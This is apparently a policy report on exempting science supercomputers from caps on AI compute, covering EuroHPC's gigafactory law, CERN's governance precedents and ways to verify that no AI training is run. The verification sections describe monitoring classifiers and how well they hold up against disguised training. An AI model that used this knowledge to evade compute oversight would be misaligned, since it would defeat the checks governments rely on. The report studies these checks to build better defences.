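The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) made AI a separate objective for EuroHPC. It allowed EuroHPC to buy supercomputers designed primarily to train large, general-purpose AI models. National centers could apply to become AI Factories if their existing machines were powerful enough for such training. Jülich, which hosts JUPITER, became an AI Factory.

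The 2024 amendment also removed three limits on upgrades, and it lists better AI capability as a reason to upgrade. Under the 2021 law, EuroHPC could upgrade a machine only once, at no more than 30 percent of its original cost, and the EU could spend at most €150 million on all upgrades through 2027.

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed building larger facilities, which it called gigafactories. The most advanced AI Factories would have up to 25,000 AI chips, enough only for mid-sized models, according to its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The next generation of models would need at least three to four times as many, or 75,000 to 100,000, which the gigafactories would hold. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because, it said, the changes were narrow and EuroHPC already worked on AI.

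National governments adopted the amendment on January 16, 2026, with every delegation voting in favor (Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026). The Commission had wanted the law to mention both civilian and security uses. The final text, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), instead drops the requirement to focus on civilian applications and adds security to the list of needs that EuroHPC's technology should serve.

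The law raised the limit on the EU's main contribution to EuroHPC from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, with some of the increase going to quantum technology. For each gigafactory, the EU pays up to 17 percent of the investment in computing equipment, and one or more countries must pay at least as much. A consortium, usually led by companies, covers the rest and the running costs. Bidding opened in July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* describes a plan for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion of private money. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the total was committed at that point.

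| Year | What the law added or removed | Main new use |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Civilian focus; one limited upgrade per machine | Research and innovation |
| 2024 | AI Factories added; upgrade limits removed | Training general-purpose AI models |
| 2026 | Gigafactories added; civilian focus removed | Training and running very large AI models |

Scientists still have their supercomputers. By January 2026, EuroHPC had bought 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A second exascale computer, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). But a single gigafactory with 75,000 chips would have almost twice as many as the 40,000-chip limit suggested earlier for all the world's exempt science.

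The Commission has also compared the gigafactories to a "CERN for AI". Others use the phrase for a publicly funded laboratory where researchers from many countries would develop AI or study how to make it safe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for one since 2017, and some later proposals would give such a laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced models. An exempt center would have nearly the opposite purpose, which is to keep a big computer available to other sciences while preventing its use for advanced AI. Arguments for a "CERN for AI" therefore don't apply to it.

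### A purpose that the owners can't change alone

EuroHPC's governments set it up to make Europe strong in computing, so they broke no promise when they adapted it to AI, which had become the most valuable use of computers. The owners of an exempt center would also be tempted to turn it toward AI, probably more strongly, because a cap would make large clusters scarce.

Requiring unanimity wouldn't help much. CERN's convention can change only if every member accepts the amendment in writing, but a unanimity rule wouldn't have stopped the EuroHPC amendment. Every delegation expected to benefit from it and voted for it.

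The gigafactory rules have a similar weakness. A company can't significantly change a gigafactory's strategic purpose without approval from a public governance body. This protects the governments that funded the site against the companies that operate it, but it gives no one else a say when both want a change.

Countries that own no part of an exempt center should have a vote on changes to its permitted uses. The simplest way to arrange this is to write those uses into both the center's charter and its exemption license. The owners could still amend the charter on their own, but the license would end automatically if they did so without the inspectorate's consent. The license should also set hardware limits, for the same reason. This arrangement is an inference from EuroHPC's history, and none of the draft AI treaties contains it.

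CERN's ban on military work would also need different wording, because it wouldn't stop a company from training a chatbot on an exempt center's computer and even publishing the result. The charter should name AI training directly and refer to the limits in the license. The duty to publish is still useful, because a project that used a million node-hours and produced no data, code or papers would deserve a closer look.

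### How CERN broke with Russia

A center with several owners also depends on those owners staying on good terms. Russia had observer status at CERN, though it was never a member, and its institutes helped build and run experiments there for decades. Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended that status. In June the council announced that it intended to let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and the agreement ended on November 30, 2024. This affected roughly 500 people who worked at CERN through Russian institutions, although some had found jobs with institutions elsewhere.

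CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, despite objections from Ukraine, so the institute's scientists could continue to take part in CERN's work. The institute's status as an intergovernmental organization gave some researchers in Russia a protection that those at the national institutes didn't have.

Removing a member would have been harder. CERN's members can expel a country for failing to meet its obligations under the convention, but invading a neighbor doesn't clearly breach a convention about physics research. The council avoided this problem because it only had to decline to renew an agreement.

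The founders of an exempt center would have to decide in advance whether a country could lose access for something unrelated to computing, such as starting a war. If it couldn't, parliaments might refuse to pay for a machine that an aggressor was using. But a country that lost access would also lose a reason to let inspectors into its own computing centers, just when other countries had become more worried about it.

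Part of the answer may be to treat each right separately. A suspended country could lose its vote and its guaranteed hours while its scientists finished projects the center had already approved. Inspectors' access should not depend on membership. CERN is a partial precedent for this gradual approach, since Russian institutes kept working there for more than two and a half years after Russia invaded Ukraine, but CERN had no inspections to protect.

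### One machine for rivals, or several regional ones

In the strongest version of a shared center, the United States and China would be joint owners. Each would have engineers in the machine room every day, so neither could easily run a large secret job there. Rivals have shared big scientific machines before. The members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and Russia stayed in after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Iran and Israel both belong to SESAME, an intense X-ray source in Jordan whose founders used CERN as a model.

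A supercomputer is harder for rivals to share than ITER. ITER costs more than any of its members wanted to spend alone, and it cannot quickly be turned into a weapon. China and the United States can each build an exascale computer without the other's help. A joint machine would also expose American chips to Chinese engineers and each country's unpublished research to the other's staff.

Past US decisions also suggest that joint ownership with China would be difficult. In 2021 the US government put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations on its export blacklist because of their military work. Since 2011, Congress has restricted direct cooperation between NASA and China, which has kept China out of the International Space Station. These precedents don't settle the matter, because a treaty that capped AI computing would itself mean that relations had changed a great deal. Still, a jointly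 owned machine seems like something the two countries might build after years of successful inspections, so it would be unwise to make the first exemptions depend on one.

A few regional centers would require less trust than a single shared one. Europe could own one, the United States and its neighbors another, and China and its partners a third, with perhaps two more in other parts of Asia, Africa or Latin America. Five centers with 8,000 H100-equivalents each would use up the 40,000-chip pool. Each could have a neutral director and resident inspectors from outside its region. Chinese inspectors would then work at the American center and Americans at the Chinese one, but neither government would have to run its research on the other's computer.

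Splitting the pool would make large simulations slower or coarser. A simulation that took one day on a single 40,000-chip machine would take five days at a regional center, if it fit in memory. A climate modeler who couldn't wait would need a grid spacing of about 1.7 kilometers instead of 1. That loss seems tolerable for most projects, but not for the few that need the largest machine anyone can build.

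In return, a political quarrel would do less damage. A scientist who lost access to one center could apply to another, which Russian physicists couldn't do when they left the world's largest accelerator. Weather services could use a second center as their backup. And no state would host more than a fifth of the exempt capacity, which matters because the centers would need protections against seizure, as multinational nuclear plants did.

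The owners of a regional center would mostly be on friendly terms and have similar interests, as the EuroHPC governments did when they all voted for gigafactories, so they might not look closely at what the host was doing. Joint ownership within a region spreads the cost and gives more scientists access to the machine, but it adds little security unless some of the people in the machine room come from countries that the owners distrust.

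## Checking that an exempt computer runs only approved science

Resident inspectors at an exempt center could not tell by looking whether the chips were simulating an ocean or training a chatbot. They would have to follow jobs from proposal to audit and compare the records with their own measurements.

An oceanographer might request 500 of the imagined climate center's 2,000 nodes for a day, or 12,000 node-hours, to simulate currents around Antarctica. If those nodes trained an AI model instead, in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Six such jobs would reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

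### Before the job runs

The oceanographer starts by submitting a proposal. OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) shows what a large center already requires. Staff review each project description for export-control problems. The lead scientist promises to keep all work within the approved scope and to report any changes, and INCITE projects report on their progress every quarter. An inspector at an exempt center would see from the proposal who the users are, what they want to find out, and how many hours they expect to need. A dishonest state could easily write a plausible proposal, so the proposal is mainly useful as a standard for judging what happens later. Peisert (2010) suggested checking in this way whether a running program fits what the user asked to do.

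The oceanographer then registers the program. Its file name doesn't reliably identify it, because users can choose any name and often leave the default, "a.out". A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, identifies an exact copy, but it changes completely if the programmer alters one character, and climate modelers alter their programs all the time. A fuzzy hash works better for programs that change because it fingerprints the file in pieces, so similar files get similar hashes. In one example, the function names in two versions of a malaria simulator scored 79 out of 100 for similarity.

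Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) tried this in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, with 5,333 program files from 92 scientific packages at the University of Basel. They withheld about a fifth of the packages from their classifier during training to see whether it would label them as unknown. It reached an F1 score of about 90 percent. F1 combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100 percent. None of the files was malicious, so the test didn't cover deliberate disguise.

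Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, applied the idea on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Their software collected fuzzy hashes and other details from 13,448 jobs run by 12 volunteers, and lost some of the information for about 0.02 percent of the jobs. It can't inspect every kind of program, and an exempt center would have to make it compulsory. Even a perfect match with a registered program wouldn't prove that a job was approved science, because many registered programs can do very different things depending on their input.

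Next, the job joins the queue. As *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) explains, users of a supercomputer declare in advance how many processors and GPUs, how much memory, and how much time they need. The scheduler starts jobs as nodes become free. An inspector can see in the scheduler's log that this project has 500 nodes for 24 hours and can check that its hours are consistent. But the host's engineers run the scheduler and could falsify the log.

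*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check called compute accounting. The center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors verify it, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This standard is hard to meet on a fast machine. A forbidden run would take about 70,000 of the climate center's 17.5 million node-hours a year, so inspectors would need to account for more than 99.6 percent of them.

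Inspectors would also have to check idle time, because the hours that the imagined license allows for idling and maintenance would fit about 36 forbidden runs a year. Idle time is the easiest part to verify, because an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one. Inspectors with their own meter on every rack could see whether supposedly idle nodes were working.

### What a running program gives away

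Once the job starts, inspectors can measure its network traffic. In the heat-plate program, much as in an ocean model, each node exchanges data mainly with the nodes that hold neighboring pieces of the grid. Other kinds of computation have different communication patterns. *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) used such patterns to identify 29 scientific codes from 1,681 logs collected at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The logs recorded which processes exchanged messages, how large the messages were and how often they were repeated. The best classifiers had an F1 score of about 88 percent.

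Most of the errors confused codes that do the same type of computation. The hardest code to recognize, a materials science program, was often mistaken for another materials science program. An inspector could tolerate such errors because the caps aren't meant to ban particular kinds of chemistry.

Processor and memory counters provide more detail. For *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) collected 721 measurements per second from each node of a 52-node Cray at Sandia National Laboratories. They trained a classifier on 11 benchmark programs, and its F1 score was above 95 percent even on inputs it hadn't seen. It also labeled cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker as unknown almost without error.

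But Ates and colleagues also tested the classifier on 58,366 jobs that ordinary users had run over six months, and it labeled nearly all of those as unknown too. This was correct, because it had been trained to recognize only the 11 benchmarks. At an exempt center, the same result would mean tens of thousands of false alarms. An alarm for unknown programs becomes useful only after the center has registered almost every program its scientists run.

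Power is simpler to measure. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one sensor on a rack of 36 nodes and ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each. At best, they detected 95 percent of a program's runs and were right 97 percent of the time when they identified it, even with other jobs on the rack. They didn't study users who try to hide what they are running. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) reports accuracy above 90 percent from activity logs, but for only three programs on two nodes.

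Numerical precision can't prove that a job is approved science. Simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers and AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, but many simulations use shorter numbers when they can. The workloads in *Minos* (2026), a study of how programs use GPUs, include a turbulence code running at 32 bits. A cheat could also train a model with 64-bit numbers, though on the climate center's chips the forbidden run would take about six weeks instead of 35 hours. Inspectors should still ask questions if a program registered as 64-bit starts doing most of its work at 16 bits.

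### Telling AI training from other work

Inspectors mainly need to know whether a job is training an AI model, so they don't have to identify every program. Two groups of researchers tested ways to check for training in 2026.

Training has a physical signature because it uses about three times as much energy as running a finished model on the same amount of text. Running a model requires only the forward pass, in which the model processes the text. Training also requires working backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updating the parameters.

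Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of chip. From 30 seconds of readings, their classifier could tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It needed data on how the readings changed over time. In a separate test, 35 percent of 286 non-training workloads did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does, so a snapshot would not have distinguished them from training.

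They also tried to beat their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, each time testing it on a family it hadn't seen. It detected 92 percent of the disguised training on average. For the hardest family, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it detected only 43 percent. An inspectorate should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it often. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguises spread over several chips, which is encouraging because training a forbidden model takes thousands of chips.

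This evidence covers little of the scientific computing that an exempt center would run. Only 65 of the runs were scientific codes, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies, and no run used more than eight chips. Nobody has shown that the method can distinguish training from an ocean model spread over 2,000 chips. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a host state could forge them unless the chips had tamper-resistant reporting.

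*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids the forgery problem by giving inspectors their own sensor, a probe clamped around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip. The probe sampled the current ten million times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognize.

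Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to disguise training. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would give inspectors more time. These tests used a single chip, while an exempt center would have thousands to monitor.

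| Study | What it measured | Test | Result | Against unfamiliar disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whalen and colleagues | Messages between processes | 29 scientific codes | F1 of 88% | Not tested |
| Ates and colleagues | 721 counters per node | 11 benchmarks, 52-node machine | F1 above 95% | Not tested |
| Copos and Peisert | Power of one rack | 12 benchmarks, 36 nodes | Up to 97% precision | Not tested |
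| Jakobsche and Ciorba | Program files | 92 scientific packages | F1 of 90% | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip readings | 162 workloads, up to 8 chips | 98% accuracy | 43% to 100% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 17 language models, 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy | 48% to 100% caught, before the extra rule |

Even an accurate classifier can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. If inspectors classified each of the climate center's 8,000 chips every 30 seconds, they would make 23 million decisions a day and, at that rate, get about 700,000 false alarms. They would have to combine the readings from a whole job over several hours. This removes random errors, but it doesn't help if an ocean model resembles training, because it will do so on all 2,000 of its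 chips. To prevent those false alarms, the center could first run each new program under supervision and record its normal pattern.

Some programs will still fit more than one category. *Minos* covers DeePMD, which uses deep learning within a simulation of moving molecules. According to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, scientific projects increasingly mix simulation, training and inference on the same machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as AI methods change. This is less of a problem for an exempt center than for a commercial data center, because neither training a chatbot nor running one is approved science.

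### Re-running a sample of jobs

After the ocean job ends, inspectors could read its logs, as under the old Security Safeguard Plans, but logs written by the host state are weak evidence of what the computer ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared work in a data center that all sides trust.

Large simulations save their complete state at intervals so they can restart after a crash. An inspector could pick one of these saved states at random, load it into the registered program on a trusted machine, run ten minutes of the job, and compare the result with the original run's output. If the host had used the computer to train a chatbot instead, it would have no genuine simulation data to hand over unless it had also run the simulation somewhere else.

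If a share q of the computing is falsely declared, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − q. The chance that at least one of n independent draws hits it is:

chance of catching the violation = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A forbidden run of 70,000 node-hours is 0.47 percent of the 15 million that the climate center may use each year. With 300 draws, inspectors have a 75 percent chance of hitting it. They need about 640 draws for a 95 percent chance.

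| Share falsely declared | 50 draws | 300 draws | 640 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 47% |
| 0.47% (one forbidden run) | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors must sample jobs with probability proportional to the node-hours each job used. Suppose the center ran 100,000 jobs in the year, and a state hid its training in six of them. If every job were equally likely to be selected, 640 draws would have only a 4 percent chance of catching at least one of the six.

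The calculation also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false job. If it did so only 80 percent of the time, inspectors would need about 800 draws for the same 95 percent chance of detection. They should also spread the draws through the year and do the re-runs promptly, because even a perfect audit in December would do little about a model that a state finished and copied in March.

Re-running ten minutes of a 500-node job takes 83 node-hours, so 640 re-runs would take about 53,000 node-hours, or a third of a percent of the center's allowance. Finding a trusted computer to run them on would be harder. One with 500 of these nodes would have 2,000 H100-equivalents, 125 times the cluster threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so it would need its own exemption. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" even without that complication. If there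 were several regional centers, inspectors could re-run one center's jobs at another. They could also take temporary control of some nodes in the same building, but they would then have to trust hardware that the host had installed.

A re-run won't always match the original digit for digit, even if nobody cheated. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) equals 0, because the computer can't store −10^16 + 1 exactly and rounds it to −10^16. When 500 nodes add up the heat in a simulated ocean, the order may depend on which node's message arrives first, so the last digit of the total can change from run to run.

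In a chaotic system such as the weather, these tiny differences grow. Two runs from the same starting state will be nearly identical after a simulated hour but may have storms in different places after a few weeks. Inspectors should therefore compare short segments and allow small differences. For longer runs, they could compare averages and quantities that must stay constant under the laws of physics. Programmers can also force a fixed order of addition, though this usually slows the program. Allowing small differences doesn't help a cheat very much, because a chatbot's parameters differ from the values in an ocean simulation by far more than rounding error.

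### When the approved science is AI training

All of these methods are less reliable at a weather center that trains its own neural networks, as ECMWF now does. An alarm for AI training would go off during approved work, and training a language model under a weather project's name could produce much the same pattern of power use and network traffic as that work.

The best protection is that weather models have so far taken little compute to train. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an AI weather model published in 2023, on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about four weeks. At half of each chip's peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, this is about 10^22 FLOP. Microsoft's Aurora, which forecasts weather, air quality and waves, took about two and a half weeks of initial training on 32 NVIDIA A100 chips, or roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP, also assuming half of peak speed. Both totals are estimates from chip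 counts and training times, and the true figures could be half or twice as large.

| Model | Purpose | Training FLOP | Share of the 10^24 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (initial training) | Weather, air quality and waves | About 8 × 10^21 | 0.8% |
| GraphCast | Weather | About 10^22 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language | About 4 × 10^24 | 400% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Language | About 5 × 10^24 | 500% |

The figures for the two language models are from Scher and colleagues. Each weather model took close to 10^22 FLOP to train, which is their approval threshold, and about a hundredth of the compute at which the ban starts. A limit of 10^23 FLOP a year on all AI training at an exempt center would therefore allow about ten models like GraphCast, but only about a fortieth of the training that DeepSeek-R1 took. Inspectors would also have to count failed attempts and small experiments, which together can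 use more compute than the final run.

Weather models of this size may not need an exempt center. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week at 8 bits, or two weeks at 16 bits, and they have slightly more memory than the 32 chips that trained GraphCast. An exempt center could run the simulations, export the results, and leave the training to an ordinary capped cluster. Its inspectors could then treat any sustained training on the exempt machine as suspicious, which is much easier to enforce than a rule that allows training only for weather models. The imagined license lets the center train weather models, but on these figures it would be better if it allowed only short training tests.

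This wouldn't suit everyone. Some researchers want to train a network while the simulation is running, so that each can correct the other, and exporting the data could take days. Future weather models may also be much larger. A center that needed an exception for such work could give inspectors the training program and data before the run. Weather data are mostly grids of numbers and a chatbot's are mostly text, so a specialist could tell them apart quickly. Inspectors could re-run parts of the training and then test the finished model. They would still have to check that the program they approved was the one that ran. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure add-on processor that could save snapshots of a chip's memory to compare with the declared job.

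### Lessons from cryptocurrency miners

People have already misused research supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by running long calculations. Employees of the nuclear center at Sarov, Russia's closed nuclear weapons city, did this between May and September 2017, mostly at night on unused computers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). After the arrests became public, Morris (2018) reported that the center had confirmed an "unsanctioned attempt" to use its computers for private purposes.

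The employees were reportedly caught when they tried to connect the mostly offline supercomputer to the internet (Dark Reading's *Russian Authorities Arrest Engineers for Cryptocurrency Mining at Nuclear Weapons Site* (2018)). A court sentenced one employee to three years and three months in a penal colony and gave another a four-year suspended sentence. A third was fined 450,000 rubles (about $7,000), according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019).

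In May 2020, attackers broke into several European research computers. EGI (2020), a federation of research computing centers, reported cryptocurrency-mining software "in some instances". Its security team described two incidents in which attackers used academic data centers for mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, the predecessor of ARCHER2, offline after someone exploited its login nodes, the shared computers where users prepare their jobs. News reports also linked this attack to mining, but the university said they were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

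CERN's *Computer Security* describes a worse case at an outside center that helps process data from CERN's particle collider. Intruders took over dozens of servers and mined cryptocurrency on them for months. In 2014, according to Copos and Peisert, researchers were caught mining on a US National Science Foundation computer.

Sarov had guards, vetted employees and an isolated computer, and the mining there still seems to have gone on for months. The miners were also easier to catch than a state would be, because they had to communicate with the outside world to collect their coins and their employer wanted them stopped. A host state training a forbidden model would need no outside connection during the run, and the center's managers might be giving the orders. Inspectors would therefore need their own sensors and the right to check supposedly unused machines at night.

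### Secrecy and readiness

Many climate models are public, but a jet engine maker would not want foreign inspectors to see its design. Fuzzy hashes and basic chip readings help because they reveal neither the program's code nor its data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses confidential computing, which would let users prove specific facts about a job without showing the job. Secrecy is much harder to maintain when a job is re-run, because the trusted center needs the program and its data. A company that refused re-runs could reasonably be limited to a capped cluster.

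The inspectors' sensors could become tools for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of neural networks and even users' text. Their classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 samples, or about 39,000 a second. An inspectorate could therefore agree to use slower probes, which would collect less information that a rival might want. Someone would still have to test how much those probes revealed.

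An exempt center could adopt some of these methods immediately, because supercomputing centers already review proposals and keep scheduler logs, and power meters are ordinary equipment. Fuzzy hashing works in trials, and the main obstacle is getting every user to accept it. The AI classifiers are promising prototypes, but nobody has tested them on a large scientific machine. Systems for tamper-resistant chip readings and a trusted center for re-runs would still have to be built. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them. They thought one version of the add-on processor could be ready to install on existing chips in under two years.

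A trial on a working supercomputer would be a sensible next step, and it wouldn't require a treaty. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provides 3,430 labeled jobs for developing classifiers, but all are AI jobs. JUPITER would be a better test because its users run both large simulations and AI training. If its operators labeled a few months of jobs and let outsiders try to identify them from power and network data alone, treaty drafters would learn how often a climate simulation is mistaken for chatbot training.

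## Building computers that suit science better than AI training

Inspectors' mistakes would matter less if an exempt computer were bad at training AI. JUPITER could finish a forbidden model in about half a day, before anyone could object. If the same run took a year, a host state that seized the machine would gain little, because other countries would have months to respond. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict chip precision to tell AI from other work. No draft treaty calls for a computer built for science alone, so the case for one has to come from existing machines.

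### Why simulations use longer numbers

Numerical precision is the number of significant digits a computer keeps. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, several for the exponent and the rest for the digits (the fraction).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Significant decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 11 | 52 | About 16 |
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | About 7 |
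| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | About 3 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | About 2 |
| 8-bit (two versions) | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | About 1 |

Suppose the plate in the heat simulation is at 20 degrees and should warm by 0.001 degrees per step. Near 20, FP16 numbers are 1/64 of a degree apart, so the computer rounds 20.001 back to 20 and the plate never warms. At 64 bits, the gap is less than 4 × 10^-15 degrees. Many simulations need a precision between these two. ECMWF has run most of its forecast model at 32 bits since 2021.

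AI training tolerates short numbers because each correction to a model's parameters is already a rough estimate from a small sample of the data, and rounding adds only a little more noise. Programs usually keep a copy of the parameters in longer numbers so that tiny corrections don't vanish as the plate's warming did. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra explains in *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (2026) that there are two 8-bit formats because the forward pass needs more digits, while the corrections need a wider range.

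### Processors with less short-number arithmetic

AI chips get most of their speed from matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of short numbers at once. Many simulations barely use these units. In the heat-plate program, each point depends on itself and four neighbors, so a matrix describing the whole plate would have a million columns but at most five nonzero entries in each row. The processor fetches a number from memory, uses it once or twice, and waits for the next. In AI training the matrices are full, so the processor can reuse each number many times.

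*Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020) examined software packages, job records and source code to see how much science would benefit from matrix units. According to slides by Domke (2021), about 9 percent of the science packages depended directly on libraries for full-matrix arithmetic, and about half depended on them directly or indirectly. Infinitely fast matrix units, an unrealistic best case, would save about half of the node-hours.

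Two benchmarks show the difference. HPCG solves equations whose matrix is mostly zeros, as in many simulations. HPL-MxP solves equations with a full matrix, doing most of the work in short numbers and correcting the answer to 64-bit accuracy. These are the June 2026 results that Dongarra lists:

| Computer | Linpack, 64-bit (exaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP exaFLOP/s per HPCG petaFLOP/s |
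|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.20 | 22.0 | 7.9 | 0.36 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.81 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 0.96 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.44 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Frontier, US | 1.35 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 0.81 |
| Aurora, US | 1.01 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 2.07 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.00 | Not submitted | 7.9 | Unknown |

Fugaku reaches 92 percent of El Capitan's speed on HPCG but only 12 percent of its speed on HPL-MxP. It has no GPUs or matrix units. Its processors handle 512 bits at a time, enough for eight 64-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit numbers, so they do 16-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic. Fugaku does well on HPCG because its memory is unusually fast for its size.

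LineShine, the world's fastest computer on Linpack, also has no GPUs. Its processors contain matrix units that accept 16-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US El Capitan*, but its score on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP is only 3.6 times its score on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers. It matches JUPITER in mixed precision and is more than twice as fast as JUPITER in 64-bit.

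TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* reports that LineShine reached 1.54 exaFLOP/s in AI training, a fifth of its score on the HPL-MxP benchmark. At that speed, it would complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

### Fugaku and its language model

Fugaku has 158,976 nodes and a peak speed of 2.15 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, according to Fujitsu, which built it with the research institute RIKEN. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100, that is about 2,170 H100-equivalents. This is a quarter of the imagined climate center's allowance and an eleventh of JUPITER's capacity, but 136 times the cluster threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

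The draft's second way to rate a chip is to multiply its speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Fugaku scores the same at 64 bits as at 16, because its speed falls by the same factor as the length rises. But if inspectors used the 64-bit figure for a chip that handled 16-bit numbers no faster than 64-bit ones, the chip would score four times its real 16-bit capacity. An exempt center that bought the safest hardware would then lose some of its allowance. Inspectors should rate chips by their fastest speed at 16 bits or fewer.

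Fugaku has already trained a chatbot model. In 2024, Japanese universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 13,824 nodes, according to Tokyo Tech. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

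That is three times the draft's approval threshold but only 3 percent of its ban threshold. The developers used less than a tenth of Fugaku. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggested that the whole machine could train a model with about 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. That run would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ban threshold, and last 11.5 times as long as the original.

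At the same efficiency, the whole machine would take about three times as long as Fugaku-LLM's training to reach the threshold for the ban itself. It would take eleven days if the chips ran at half their peak speed, or a month if training reached the same fraction of the benchmark score as on LineShine. So Fugaku is much safer to exempt than JUPITER, but its inspectors would still have to stop a breakout within weeks.

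### Locks on precision

A center could disable the low-precision number formats on ordinary chips instead of buying different ones. An H100's matrix units perform 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, compared with 989 trillion at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. If a lock left only 64-bit arithmetic, the chip would keep its full native 64-bit speed but train AI about 30 times more slowly than at 8 bits, and JUPITER would need two weeks for the forbidden training run.

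Limiting short-number arithmetic would also slow some scientific work. One method that Dongarra describes solves a set of equations roughly in short numbers, measures the remaining error at 64 bits, and corrects the answer until it is accurate enough. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, this is more than eight times as fast and as energy-efficient as solving everything at 64 bits. A weather center that uses 32-bit numbers would want an exception for them, but that exception would also make AI training faster.

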